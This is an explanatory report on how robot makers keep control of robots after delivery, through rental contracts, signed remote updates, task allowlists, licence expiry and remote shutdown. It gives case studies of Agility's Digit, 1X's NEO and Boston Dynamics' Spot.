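# How manufacturers control robots after delivery: rental contracts, remote updates, task limits and remote shutdown

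## What a vendor can still control once a robot is in use

If a robot runs on software, the company that made the robot or its software (the vendor) can still control it after delivery. The vendor can change the robot's programs, decide who may log in, switch features on and off and, in some cases, stop the robot altogether. Fleet control is this continuing power over many robots at once, which a vendor exercises through contracts, user accounts, cloud services and software. Vendors want it mostly for commercial reasons, such as repairing faults, collecting rent and avoiding bad publicity.

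Fleet control may also become more important now that companies build robots that can attempt many different tasks. One way to make such robots acceptable in a warehouse or a kitchen is to limit each one to a few permitted tasks. Whether this works depends on how well the limits hold against people with a reason to remove them, such as owners, resellers and thieves.

### From delivery to the first job

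Suppose a warehouse company takes delivery of a two-legged robot to carry plastic bins from shelves to a conveyor belt. The vendor's first means of control is the contract. The company may have bought the robot outright, or it may pay for the robot's use or work while the vendor usually remains the owner, an arrangement called robot-as-a-service (RaaS). Either kind of contract can restrict what the robot does. For example, Intrinsic, which supplies software for industrial robots, can limit a customer's order to "testing and evaluation", which under its terms means that the robot may not handle products or contribute to commercial operations. The terms also prohibit use in nuclear facilities, air traffic control and weapons systems. A contract cannot physically stop the robot, so enforcing it takes a court or one of the vendor's technical controls.

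Using a robot requires a login. Before a program can send commands to Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, it must authenticate itself, synchronise its clock with the robot's and acquire a "lease", according to the company's guide for programmers, *Robot Services*. A vendor that runs the account system for a robot can refuse the login. Vendors can also leave robots idle by withholding jobs, because the fleet platform, the software that assigns jobs and connects the robots to the warehouse's stock records, often runs in the vendor's cloud.

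Usage rules specify who may use the robot, where and for what. The strictest kind is a task allowlist, which limits the robot to the tasks listed. A geofence similarly limits where it may operate. The vendor can store these rules in the cloud or on the robot. Spot stores a licence on board, and a program can use the *License Service* in the robot's programming interface to check when the licence is valid and whether it enables a particular feature.

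The control model, the learned program that turns sensor readings and instructions into movement, is the layer below the rules. Below that is the motor software, which drives the individual joints. A vendor can replace either of them remotely. Boston Dynamics separately restricts joint-level control to robots with a special licence installed, according to its *Spot Release Notes*. Under its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale*, the buyer of one such licence acknowledges that programming at this level may make the robot behave in unexpected ways.

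Hardware is the lowest layer. The vendor cannot replace a circuit board over the internet, so its influence over hardware depends on decisions it made at the factory, such as which cryptographic keys to store in the chips, whether to close the test ports, and whether to fit a stop button.

Each layer depends on the ones below it. An allowlist in the cloud has no effect on a robot whose owner has installed a different control model, and protecting the control model doesn't help once another computer drives the motors.

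### How a remote update works

A remote update is new software, or a new control model, that a robot receives over a network. *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran, 2021), a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, describes the process for connected devices in general. Robots can follow the same process.

The vendor's engineers build the software update and write a companion file, the manifest, which identifies the devices the update is for, its place in the sequence of versions and where to store it. They then sign the files by using a secret key to compute a number from them, called a digital signature. The robot holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them. If anyone alters a single character of the files, the check fails.

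The vendor uploads the package to a server and notifies the robots. A careful vendor updates a few robots first and waits to see the results before updating the rest. Moran does not prescribe this, but his architecture includes a "status tracker" that shows which devices have received an update and which are still waiting, information a vendor needs for a staged release.

Each robot fetches the manifest and checks that its signature is valid, that the update fits the robot's model, and that it is newer than the version already running. The robot downloads the software only if these checks pass, then verifies and stores it. After a restart, a small start-up program (the bootloader) verifies the software again before running it. *Automotive HSMs* (Medam and Bruce, 2026) describes how this start-up check works in cars. Code that nobody can change after manufacture checks the bootloader, the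 bootloader checks the next program, and so on. If someone tampers with the stored software after installation, the vehicle's controller should reject it at the next start.

Some updates fail anyway. Moran allows the device either to start from another valid copy it already holds or to obtain a fresh one. *Secure User-friendly Blockchain Modular Wallet Design Using Android & OP-TEE* (2025) explains that Android phones use the first method. The phone has two storage slots and writes the new version into the idle one while it keeps running from the other. It then restarts into the new version and marks it as good only after a successful start, so a power cut halfway through does no lasting harm. A robot needs extra care because it may be holding a bin when the update arrives. Moran notes that, for safety reasons, a device may need its user's confirmation before it installs anything.

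He also describes a stronger form of consent, in which a device in critical infrastructure may reject any update that isn't signed by both the software's author and the device's operator. If a robot maker adopted this, the customer could veto any change, so the vendor could no longer impose new restrictions after the sale. Vendors may be unlikely to propose it for that reason.

### What a signature proves

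A valid signature shows that software came from whoever holds the signing key and was not altered on the way. A robot that checks signatures will reject a program substituted by a stranger on the network, as well as a damaged download. If the robot also keeps a protected version counter, it will refuse an old release with known weaknesses, even if that release's signature is still valid.

A secure start-up check does not help if someone replaces the computer, because the robot's own electronics perform the check and a substitute computer need not perform one. Medam and Bruce assume that carmakers cannot prevent physical access to vehicles, and that attackers may remove a control unit and work on it without time pressure; special security chips make this harder and more expensive but not impossible. Cheap machines may not have these chips. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for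 UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) reports that many low-cost drones lack built-in support for a secure start-up check, and that even with this support, protecting and changing signing keys across a whole fleet is difficult.

Stolen keys are worse, because a thief with the vendor's secret key can produce malicious software that every machine accepts as genuine. Medam and Bruce also include insiders with access to the signing system among the possible attackers. They rate the impact of an intruder in the update servers as very high, since the intruder could reach all the vehicles from there.

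A signature does not show that the software is any good. If the vendor signs something harmful, through carelessness or malice or because a government ordered it, the robots will install it. Customers who agree to updates are agreeing to what Moran calls "essentially authorized remote code execution". *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of controls built into AI chips, points out that an update may also change the rules by which a device accepts later updates.

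### When a robot can do more than its buyer ordered

These controls mattered less for older industrial robots. An arm that welds one seam on a car door does nothing else until an engineer reprograms it, so it would be of little use to a thief.

A vision-language-action model is a control model that takes camera images and instructions in ordinary language, and it can attempt many different tasks. It uses the same learned parameters for all of them, and the instruction selects the task. If the warehouse robot runs on such a model, it may carry bins today and, on a different instruction, try to open a cabinet or pick up a knife without new programming. Researchers advertise this breadth, as in the title of Kevin Black and colleagues' 2025 paper, *π0.5: A Vision-Language-Action Model with Open-World Generalization*, but a title doesn't show how often a robot would succeed. Researchers are still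 developing tests for this, and *MESA* (2026) proposes a framework for evaluating how well robots generalise. Even a modest success rate is enough to make control important, because a robot that pours boiling water correctly half the time is no safer than one that always does.

This robot keeps to its bins mostly because it isn't permitted to do other work, rather than because it is unable to. Permission is the weaker safeguard, since it lasts only as long as the layer that enforces it, while an inability would survive resale, theft or the vendor's bankruptcy. The restriction may also check the wrong thing, because an allowlist of instructions doesn't assess the movements that cause harm. For example, "put the box down" is a harmless instruction unless someone is standing under the box.

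### Three ways to stop a robot

People use "kill switch" for three different things, and it is worth keeping them apart.

An emergency stop is a control at or near the robot that halts its motion at once and needs no contact with the vendor. Spot can have both hardware and software versions. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes the software version, in which one or more computers outside the robot must keep checking in, each time answering a small challenge that proves the link is live. If a computer fails to check in within its time limit, the robot cuts power to its motors. For the one computer that older versions of the system required, the maximum limit is 65,530 seconds, or about 18 hours, so whoever sets it has to choose a far shorter one if the stop is to protect anybody. Since software version 3.3, Spot can also operate without this service. Spot needs power to stay standing,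 so Boston Dynamics warns that an abrupt cut makes it drop and recommends a command that sits the robot down first.

A vendor can disable a robot over a network if it is stolen or the customer hasn't paid, but the robot must be connected. PickNik, which sells the robot-control software MoveIt Pro, can suspend a customer's licence, but its *License Monitoring* states that the software detects a suspension only when it validates the licence online. A robot that stays offline keeps working until some other limit stops it.

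The other limit is licence expiry. The software stops working after a set time unless the vendor renews permission, so the vendor does not have to send a stop signal. MoveIt Pro will not start without an active licence, and its offline permissions also expire after a set period. Intrinsic requires its customers' equipment to check in online periodically, and its service may stop working on equipment that misses the deadline. Renewal does not strictly require the internet. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes, in the case of AI chips, that a licence can arrive by any channel. Licence checks can also lock out customers who have paid, since PickNik warns that a wrong system clock can make validation fail.

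An incident in Beijing in August 2026 suggests that neither of the vendor's methods helps a person standing next to a malfunctioning robot. At the World Robot Conference (19 to 23 August), a visitor filmed a humanoid that collapsed at its stand and rolled about on the floor while staff tried and failed to bring it under control. RIA Novosti's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026) confirms this, based on a video report by the Chinese portal Cnwest. The cause is less certain. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) states that the remote-control connection "reportedly" failed before the fall and that engineers struggled to power the machine down. *Robot umanoidi fuori controllo in Cina, i video dei malfunzionamenti*, from the Italian agency Adnkronos, also attributes the incident to a remote control that stopped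 working. Mala Bhargava, a columnist for the Indian newspaper Mint, wrote that staff had to pin the robot down to switch it off. RIA Novosti, NDTV and Mint name neither the maker nor any technical investigation, and much of the coverage is based on social media clips.

If these accounts are right, the link that failed connected the robot to a remote control. No report mentions a vendor's cloud. The staff needed a way to stop the robot that worked without the link. The Vietnamese newspaper Báo Lâm Đồng drew the same conclusion in *Sự cố robot hình người mất kiểm soát quẫy đạp liên tục*, writing that a robot should normally lock its joints or cut its power when it loses the control signal. This robot may have had a stop button that nobody could reach while it thrashed. Bhargava asks for a physical switch on home robots that cuts power to movement and doesn't depend on Wi-Fi or the cloud, which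 seems the least a buyer should expect.

### Four questions for every case

Vendors describe their controls in similar language, and the controls differ a great deal in strength. Four questions bring out most of the difference.

1. Does the limit work without a connection? A rule stored on the robot can go on working offline. A rule in the cloud either lapses when the link drops or has to stop the robot altogether, which punishes customers with bad networks.
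2. Who owns the machine? A vendor that still owns the robot can demand it back. A buyer can sell it to someone who never signed the contract.
3. Can its software or computer be replaced? If so, the vendor's rules bind only those who leave the original in place. Some makers sell robots for reprogramming, and control models that anyone can download make a replacement easier to find.
4. Who else could use the vendor's channel? A path that reaches every robot in a fleet is just as useful to a thief with the signing key, to a resentful employee, or to a government with power over the vendor.

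## A humanoid rented by the warehouse: Agility Robotics' Digit

Digit, a two-legged robot that Agility Robotics builds in Salem, Oregon, carries plastic bins to a conveyor belt in a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia. It is about 5 feet 9 inches tall and lifts up to 35 pounds, according to GeekWire. The warehouse rents Digit, so the case shows how much keeping ownership helps a vendor limit a robot to its permitted work.

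### The agreement with GXO

GXO Logistics runs warehouses for other companies, and the one in Flowery Branch serves the clothing brand SPANX. GXO tried Digit there in late 2023 and signed a multi-year RaaS agreement in June 2024. GXO (2024) announced this as the first formal commercial deployment of humanoid robots and the first under RaaS, though this is the two companies' own claim. Wheeled robots bring bins, called totes, to Digit, whose narrow job is to lift them onto conveyors, according to Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics, GXO sign multi-year humanoid deployment agreement*.

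The companies announced the deal without publishing the contract. The announcement leaves out the terms that matter most for control, such as which tasks GXO may give the robots, who can approve new tasks, and what would entitle Agility to take the robots back.

Since then Agility has found more customers, though the business is still small. By September 2026 it reported nine customer sites and more than 65,000 operating hours (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). It lists the car-parts maker Schaeffler, Toyota Motor Manufacturing Canada and the online retailer Mercado Libre as Digit users. Amazon, an early investor, has completed several pilots, and Agility hopes to work with it again once the next model is out. At Flowery Branch, Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes, according to a GXO figure repeated in MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq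 as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026), but that total doesn't measure how often a person had to step in.

Agility calls these "proven, active commercial deployments", while The Robot Report described Digit in June 2026 as being in commercial trials. Agility's accounts better support The Robot Report's description. Sankar (2026), in *Agility Robotics*, an analysis for the investment firm Dynamo, infers from Agility's stock-market filing that all its RaaS revenue for 2025 was included in the $213,349 it reported for services. That amount would pay for about two robots for a year at the price Agility quotes for its next model. Agility's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,000, and it began trading on Nasdaq on 5 November that year, according to Infobae's *Agility debutó en la bolsa como la primera empresa de robots humanoides* (2026).

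Agility also cites more than $300 million in orders for the next model, Digit 5, all from one unnamed customer that has ordered 1,000 robots on a three-year RaaS contract. The robots must first meet undisclosed targets for output, availability and accuracy in placing objects. Humanoid rental has so far been tried only on a small scale, and nobody appears to have publicly tested whether a customer or thief could remove a rented Digit's limits.

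### What Arc does

Agility's fleet platform, Arc, runs in the cloud. *Agility Robotics Develops Cloud Automation Platform for Robot Fleet Management* (Price, 2024) explains that setting up a site begins with a map of the building, and that Arc can share maps and navigation data among the robots. Someone then defines a workflow, which in Flowery Branch means moving totes from the wheeled robots to the conveyor. Arc connects to the warehouse's software and coordinates each handoff between the machines.

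While the robots work, Arc displays their status, how much they move and how long they run between incidents. Customers can use it to trace faults and contact support. Agility Robotics promises continuous software releases through the same platform.

This gives Agility considerable leverage, since it could probably idle a Digit just by withholding jobs. Agility does not seem to have explained publicly how long a Digit would keep working if a customer cut the connection. If the robot could go on repeating its last workflow offline, Agility would have less leverage than the design of Arc suggests.

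### How a new task would reach a Digit

Suppose GXO wanted its Digits to unload boxes from pallets as well. Agility does not appear to have published an approval procedure, but what is known about the business suggests roughly this sequence:

1. GXO and Agility negotiate a trial and a price, and either can refuse. A proof of concept at a customer's site costs $500,000, Infobae reports, so customers are unlikely to ask for new tasks on a whim.
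2. Agility trains the control model to unload pallets, largely in simulation. GXO has no say in this beyond describing what it needs.
3. Agility releases the new software to the robots. Whether GXO could decline the update depends on the contract.
4. Staff map the unloading area, define the workflow in Arc and connect it to the warehouse software. GXO has to cooperate, because the floor and the stock system are under its control.
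5. GXO, as the employer on site, decides whether the new work area is safe enough for its staff. Agility would probably want to agree too, since an injury would hurt both companies.
6. The warehouse software starts requesting pallet jobs. From here on, nobody is likely to approve each job separately.

Training is probably the slowest of these steps, and Agility is trying to shorten it. According to a case study by NVIDIA, which supplies the simulator, Agility expects larger control models to let Digit adapt to new workflows "in hours rather than weeks". This is a forecast in a supplier's marketing material, and nobody has shown it working across customer sites. But if a future control model can already unload pallets when it arrives, the second and third steps will be unnecessary, and adding that task will require only settings and paperwork.

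### Why Digit does only one job

Four things keep Digit to its totes, and the customer can change only some of them.

One limit on Digit's tasks is its ability. Digit 4, the current model, has mainly handled totes since its first commercial deployments, according to Clubic's *Agility dévoile Digit 5, un robot humanoïde*. Agility controls the training, so a customer cannot extend the robot's abilities without replacing its software or its computer. A renter who did that would be tampering with a robot they don't own.

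Digit is also limited to the workflows enabled in Arc, even if it is capable of other jobs. The customer probably has some control over these workflows. Agility presents workflow definition as one of Arc's features, and its chief executive, Peggy Johnson, said in 2024 that warehouse employees who used to do physical work were becoming managers of the robots (Fortune, 2024). These managers can presumably send totes to a different conveyor, but it is less clear whether they could set up an entirely new kind of job without Agility.

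Physical barriers enclose Digit 4's work area. The customer controls the building and needs no software to move a fence, so it can change these barriers without Agility. Doing so would be reckless, because the robot's safety assessment is little evidence that it is safe without its fence. Agility says that Digit 4 passed this independent assessment, against US workplace safety standards, while working behind barriers on a customer's production line.

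The last limit is the contract, which both parties must normally agree to amend. It can forbid a task that the robot is able to do, just as the Intrinsic terms restrict some orders to testing.

Digit 5 would loosen the limits on what the robot can do and where it can work. Agility designed it to share a floor with people, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. Its sensors detect anyone nearby, and a separate safety controller makes the robot respond, for example by stopping or sitting down, if someone comes too close. It has interchangeable grippers, and Agility wants it to unload pallets, tend machines, assemble kits of parts and inspect goods. The first customers should receive it in the first half of 2027.

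If Digit 5 works as planned, a customer that rents it only to move totes will have an unfenced robot that can do much more. The safety controller would still protect people who stand too close, but it doesn't restrict which jobs the robot does. Only Arc's settings and the contract would do that, and Agility can relax both with the customer's agreement.

### What the law lets the owner do

Because Agility keeps title to a rented Digit, it may have legal remedies that a seller would not. US states have enacted versions of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law for business transactions, and its Article 2A covers leases of goods. (A lease here means a rental contract. It has nothing to do with the software "lease" that a program needs before it can command Spot.)

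The Illinois General Assembly's *Lessor's right to possession of goods*, one state's version of the rule, lets the lessor take the goods back after certain defaults by the customer, such as failing to pay rent on time. The lessor may instead leave them in place and "render unusable any goods employed in trade or business". It can do either without a court order if it avoids a "breach of the peace", which roughly means violence or a confrontation likely to lead to it.

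Remote disablement seems to fit this rule well, although the section does not mention software. If a customer stopped paying, Agility could disable the robots without a confrontation at the loading dock. Even with legal permission, Agility would still need a way to stop a robot that the customer had taken offline.

Agility can use the remedy only after a default, and giving a robot an unapproved job is a default only if the contract prohibits it. The breach must also either substantially reduce the value of the contract to Agility or be one for which the contract allows repossession. A company that wanted to use Article 2A to enforce a task allowlist would therefore have to write the allowlist into its contracts, along with the right to disable robots used for other tasks.

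Courts also have to decide what counts as a breach of the peace. NCS Credit's *Your UCC Filing Provides You with the Right of Repossession* describes a Michigan dispute under a parallel rule for lenders whose loans are secured on equipment. A landlord had changed the locks on a building and was preparing to auction equipment inside, and the appeal court found no breach of the peace. Changing a lock, like disabling a machine, denies the use of equipment without force. But a two-legged robot that loses power while carrying a tote may fall on somebody, and a lessor would find a shutdown that caused an injury much harder to defend.

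Article 2A may not even apply. In its accounts, Agility treats its deployments as service contracts because it considers that the customer is paying for a working Digit and does not control a particular machine. A court would not be bound by this accounting judgement, but if it agreed, Agility would have to rely on its contract and its ordinary rights as an owner. It is also uncertain whether the law of Georgia or some other state governs GXO's contract.

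The lease does little to protect Agility against theft, because a thief isn't a party to it. Agility would have to rely on the police or on whatever technical controls the robot has.

### Does renting make a robot safer?

The best argument for RaaS as a safety control is that the vendor still owns and maintains the robot after delivery. A customer that sold its rented Digit would be selling Agility's property, so rented robots have no lawful second-hand market. Maintenance gives Agility a reason to inspect the robots, and a stolen Digit would lose its maintenance and updates. Through Arc, Agility can also see how the fleet is performing and might notice a robot doing unusual work. These are advantages over a sale, at least while the customer keeps the robots connected and cooperates.

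They help Agility enforce a limit that it wants to keep, but Agility has a commercial interest in a robot that does more. Renting a Digit 5 costs about $8,500 a month plus $25,000 for deployment, or $535,000 over the five years Agility assumes a robot will last. A buyer would pay about $400,000 over the same period, including the software and maintenance subscription. Sankar estimates Agility's costs at $240,000 either way, which leaves $295,000 from a rented robot and $160,000 from a sold one. Agility therefore has a strong reason to rent, if customers keep renewing.

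Whether a customer renews depends on how busy the robot is. By Sankar's figures, a Digit that works a single shift five days a week costs about $49 an hour, against $24 to $28 for a warehouse worker. The robot matches the worker's cost only at roughly 330 hours a month, or about two shifts a day. A warehouse with one shift's worth of totes would want a second task to fill the rest of the day. The monthly fee is fixed, so Agility would earn nothing extra from that task at first, but refusing to allow it might lose Agility the customer when the contract ended. Investors add to the pressure to allow it, since potential buyers of robotics companies pay more for recurring revenue and heavily used machines, according to a source quoted by ION Analytics, a financial news service.

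This incentive is weaker for dangerous uses, because Agility would gain little from them and, as the owner, would risk both the robot and its reputation. RaaS may therefore be fairly good at preventing uses that would embarrass the vendor, but poor at keeping a capable robot to one job when both companies would profit from a second. While the contracts are private, outsiders can't check which uses Agility allows, or even whether the agreement with GXO limits Digit to moving totes or simply describes that as the first job.

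Many of Agility's customers may buy their robots rather than rent them. Outright sales of robots made up 87% of its revenue in 2025, including five that an unnamed investor ordered for $1.05 million. Agility's remaining control over a robot it has sold comes from the subscription, which is about $36,000 a year for a Digit 5. A second owner might decide not to pay it. Agility keeps title to the robots it rents out, but its creditors could claim them if it became insolvent.

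## A general-purpose robot in the home: 1X's NEO and its permitted chores

The California company 1X intends its humanoid robot, NEO, for ordinary homes with children, pets and kitchen knives, and promises that it will keep learning new chores. Digit, by contrast, does one job behind a fence, for a company with safety staff. Any list of permitted tasks has to cover far more situations in a home than in a warehouse. The first customers will also own their robots, so 1X can't simply demand them back.

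### What the customer gets

NEO stands 5 feet 6 inches tall, weighs 66 pounds and costs $20,000. Customers can instead subscribe for $499 a month, but they will receive the robot later than buyers, according to the launch statement, *1X NEO Home Robot Order Today* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025). The subscription runs for at least six months, according to a review by Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025). Buyers get a three-year warranty and need no subscription, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*.

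1X (2026) announced in April that full production had begun in Hayward, California, and that the first robots were going to its own laboratory and internal home testing. In November 1X was still taking $200 deposits. In its Czech overview *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, SMARTmania expected only some American customers to receive a robot before the end of the year. There seems to be no independent review of a NEO in a customer's home yet, so the evidence consists of 1X's promises and a few demonstrations.

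1X promises "basic autonomy" from the first day, meaning that NEO will open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights at night. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* says the robot probably can't handle a task alone if it takes more than 30 seconds. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, was more optimistic, telling Stern he expected NEO to do "most of the things in your home autonomously" when it shipped, though with varying quality. OODAloop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* notes that 1X has not specified which functions will need no human help.

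Stern tested an earlier version of the robot than the one on sale, and a person wearing a virtual-reality (VR) headset controlled it throughout. It took 67 seconds to fetch a bottle of water from the refrigerator, according to Notebookcheck's *Humanoid home robot tested*, and two minutes to fold a shirt. It nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher. Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, saw "a major gap" between this performance and the robot that 1X was promising.

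Other companies have the same difficulty, and for now, clumsiness limits home robots more than any rule does. According to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* in Market Business News, 1X's rival Figure reported in September 2026 that its robots completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, after training for the same tasks elsewhere.

### The operator in the headset

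When NEO doesn't know a chore, the owner can book an "Expert", a 1X employee in the United States who controls the robot remotely. According to SMARTmania, the owner sets the time in advance and then gives the operator access by voice or on a phone. While the operator is connected, the light rings on NEO's ears shine in a different colour. The operator sees through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head and can hear the room.

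Owners can declare rooms off limits, and 1X promises to blur people in the picture. Owners can also opt out of having their data used to improve the robot, according to the 1X answers quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*. The owner therefore approves the session, the rooms and the use of data, but 1X describes no further approval for individual objects or movements.

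A human operator can be a better safeguard than a list of permitted commands, because a person can notice a toddler wandering into the kitchen and make the robot put down the pan. But the operator is there only during booked sessions. Blurring people in the operator's view may also make it harder to tell who is about to take something from NEO's hand. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* notes that a headset gives operators little sense of whether a surface is soft or fragile, and suggests that the link probably adds a delay.

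NEO's owner can also operate it from anywhere in the world, using the mobile app and a VR device. 1X does not appear to have published what it forbids its own operators to do. Those rules won't restrain an owner unless the robot's software also enforces them.

1X also intends its operators to be a temporary safeguard. Each session gives the company data that should help NEO do the same chore alone, so 1X expects to need fewer operators as the robot learns.

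### What NEO may not do

*Neo Cooking with Nick*, 1X's account of a video it made with a guest, says the first users won't be able to have NEO cook. 1X wants the robot to gain experience with safer tasks "before handling sharp or hot objects". In the video, a remotely operated prototype, NEO Beta, seasoned a steak, flipped it and took it out of the pan. The hardware can evidently cook, so the exclusion is 1X's choice. SMARTmania describes cooking as completely blocked at first but doesn't explain how.

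According to Road to VR, Børnich also told Stern that NEO can't pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things. *From AI Slop to Robotics Slop*, a commentary in Artificial Corner, attributes this to several layers of safety systems, which suggests that the software blocks such actions. 1X's published material doesn't confirm that, and "can't" might equally mean that operators have instructions not to pick up these things.

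Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot* also lists households with young children as excluded. Such a rule would matter a great deal for safety, but Particle.news only summarises other coverage, and 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) do not include it.

| Exclusion | Kind of limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking, at first | Probably a software refusal | 1X confirms the exclusion but not the method |
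| Hot or sharp objects | Software refusal or operator rule | Børnich's statement; Artificial Corner points to software |
| Carrying more than 55 pounds, or 18 pounds on an arm | Physical limit | 1X's specifications |
| Putting the body under water | Physical limit: the body is only splash-proof, though the hands are waterproof | 1X's specifications |
| Rooms the owner marks as off limits | Software refusal, set by the owner | 1X's promise, with no published test |
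| Commercial use and resale | Written instruction | 1X's pre-order terms |
| Homes with young children | Written eligibility rule, if it exists | Particle.news only |

The physical limits are the most dependable, since they apply equally to the control model, a 1X operator, the owner and a thief. Limited force and a padded body reduce the harm if NEO bumps into someone, but they do little about dangerous objects. The robot in Stern's test couldn't crack a walnut, apparently because 1X had deliberately favoured sensitivity over force, according to Notebookcheck, but a knife needs little force to cut. An arm that holds 18 pounds can hold a carving knife or a kettle of boiling water, and 1X lists a top hand speed of 8 metres a second.

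### Why a list of chores is hard to enforce

Redwood, the control model that 1X developed for NEO, uses images and language to perform many chores. A task allowlist for such a model would naturally be a list of phrases, such as "fetch an item" or "clear the table". Whether a chore causes harm depends on what the robot is holding and who is nearby, which the phrase may not mention.

"Bring me the knife" is the easiest request to check, because a filter can block any request containing the word "knife". But the filter will also block the request when it comes from an adult who wants to slice bread, and it will miss the knife if the adult asks for "the thing beside the bread".

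1X would surely want to let NEO clear the table, but a knife may be lying among the plates. The task limit must therefore apply to the objects NEO picks up as well as the wording of the request. A separate program could identify each object before NEO closes its hand, and stop the grip if the object is sharp. NEO would then clear the plates and leave the knife for a person.

This depends on how well the program recognises knives. Suppose it recognises 99 out of 100, and 10,000 homes with a NEO, about a year of 1X's initial production, each leave one knife on the table every day. The robots would still pick up about 100 knives a day. Most would end up harmlessly in the sink, but sometimes a child would be standing there.

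"Hand that to the child" doesn't name the object. The robot has to work out what "that" means, perhaps from a pointing finger, and which person is the child. Handing over a picture book is harmless, and a check for hot, sharp and heavy objects should catch a knife. But the same check would let through a bottle of pills or a small battery, which are safe to hand to an adult but which a toddler might swallow.

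A usage rule that handled all three requests would have to consider the action, the object, the recipient and the surroundings together. Twenty actions, 500 household objects and five kinds of recipient already make 50,000 combinations, without counting circumstances such as whether a child is running. With a strict allowlist, NEO would refuse every combination 1X hadn't approved, including much of the work its owner bought it to do. A second learned model could assess each situation instead and would cover more cases, but its mistakes would be harder to predict.

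1X can't rely on leaving dangerous skills out of the training either. In January 2026 it introduced the 1X World Model, which generates a short video of how a task should look and then converts the video into movements. SMARTmania reports that the model draws on a huge quantity of internet video, and that 1X claims this lets it handle objects and tasks nobody has demonstrated to it. Such a model may be able to generate movements for using a knife even if 1X never trained it to use one. It still needs 12 seconds of computing to plan five seconds of movement, and it has trouble with pouring.

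### Updates that add chores

1X can change NEO's limits after delivery by remote update. If one NEO cut somebody, 1X could block every connected NEO from handling knives at once, without waiting for owners to send their robots back. A manufacturer can't do this with a household appliance whose software is fixed.

Withdrawing a skill may be difficult, though. A general control model has no separate knife program to delete, so 1X would have to retrain the model, return to an older one or add a rule against handling knives. The rule would probably be quickest, but the "clear the table" problem would arise again.

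1X mostly advertises updates that add skills. Jang and colleagues promise that NEO "grows in abilities with every software update", and when 1X introduced the World Model, it claimed that NEO could now act "across countless scenarios". Its explanation for postponing cooking also implies that it will allow cooking later. Someone who pays $20,000 for a robot that opens doors and fetches things is paying largely for future updates, so 1X has a strong commercial reason to permit more chores. A vendor can also use updates to remove a limit entirely, as the drone maker DJI did with flight restrictions.

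A safety assessment of NEO therefore applies only to the software that the robot was running when it was assessed. A family might accept a robot that fetches water bottles and find a year later that it carries hot pans. 1X does not appear to have explained whether it would ask the family before making such a change.

### What the terms leave open

The *Pre-Order Terms* restrict NEO to "personal, domestic use only" and forbid customers from reselling or distributing it. They set no specific penalty for breaking these rules, and a second owner would not have agreed to them. SlashGear describes the $20,000 purchase as "full ownership", which fits poorly with the ban on resale.

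The terms don't address most other questions of control, including suspending a robot after delivery, disabling it remotely, refusing an update or losing the connection. A minimum number of months may apply to subscriptions, but the terms don't specify what happens to the robot if a later payment fails. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers the website and orders but contains nothing specific about the robot's cameras or operator sessions.

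Customers must also accept separate Terms of Sale, which may cover these points, but 1X presents them only at purchase. A customer who dislikes them can cancel within 14 days of 1X's invitation to order and recover the deposit. Other vendors are more open about such terms. Intrinsic's *Robot Operating Terms of Service*, for example, require customers to check in online at least once a month.

What NEO can do offline will depend partly on its design. 1X runs perception, reasoning and safety-critical functions on the robot's own computer, but SMARTmania reports that NEO also sends some sensor data to 1X's servers to complete certain tasks. Without a connection, a remote operator couldn't control NEO, and the robot might be unable to do some chores but still do others. An owner could then keep it offline to avoid a remote suspension or an update that removed a skill.

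Losing the connection to the remote operator during a session is a more immediate danger. SlashGear describes a Tesla robot that collapsed on camera in December 2025 after its operator apparently disconnected. 1X does not appear to have explained what NEO would do if it lost its connection while carrying a glass.

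## A robot sold with a revocable licence: Boston Dynamics' Spot

Boston Dynamics put Spot, its four-legged robot, on general sale in 2020 for just under $75,000. Buyers own the robot but only license its software, and Boston Dynamics can end the licence if they misuse the robot. 1X's published terms for NEO don't clearly give 1X this kind of control over a robot it has sold. The licence gives Boston Dynamics less control in practice than its terms suggest, because the company must first learn of the misuse and may then have to wait until the robot's permission to operate expires.

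### What the buyer owns

Under version 1.24 of Boston Dynamics' sale terms, issued in December 2025, the customer takes ownership of the hardware on delivery, but not of the software. The software includes the programs that run the robot, the controller apps and the programming interfaces. The customer may not sell, rent or transfer the software, and may use it only with the robot and for the period set in the sales order.

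Spot can't walk without its licensed software, so a customer who owns the legs, motors and cameras outright still needs Boston Dynamics' continuing permission to use them together.

### Four uses that end the licence

Clause 11.1 of the sale terms ends the licence "automatically and immediately" in four situations:

- The customer intentionally uses Spot to harm or intimidate a person or animal, as a weapon, or to enable a weapon.
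- The customer uses Spot, or tries to, for an illegal or "ultra-hazardous" purpose, meaning roughly one where a malfunction could be expected to kill or badly injure someone or cause extensive damage.
- The customer uses Spot in a home or other consumer setting in an "unstructured" way.
- A customer who bought Spot at an academic discount uses it for non-academic work.

In each of these cases, the clause also allows Boston Dynamics to "disable some or all Product functionality". The company doesn't have to give notice, allow time to correct the problem or hear an appeal. By contrast, the *Orbit™ Terms and Conditions of Subscription* (2025), which cover its fleet platform, give customers 30 days to fix a breach before the company can end the subscription for it. Those terms contain nothing about disabling robots.

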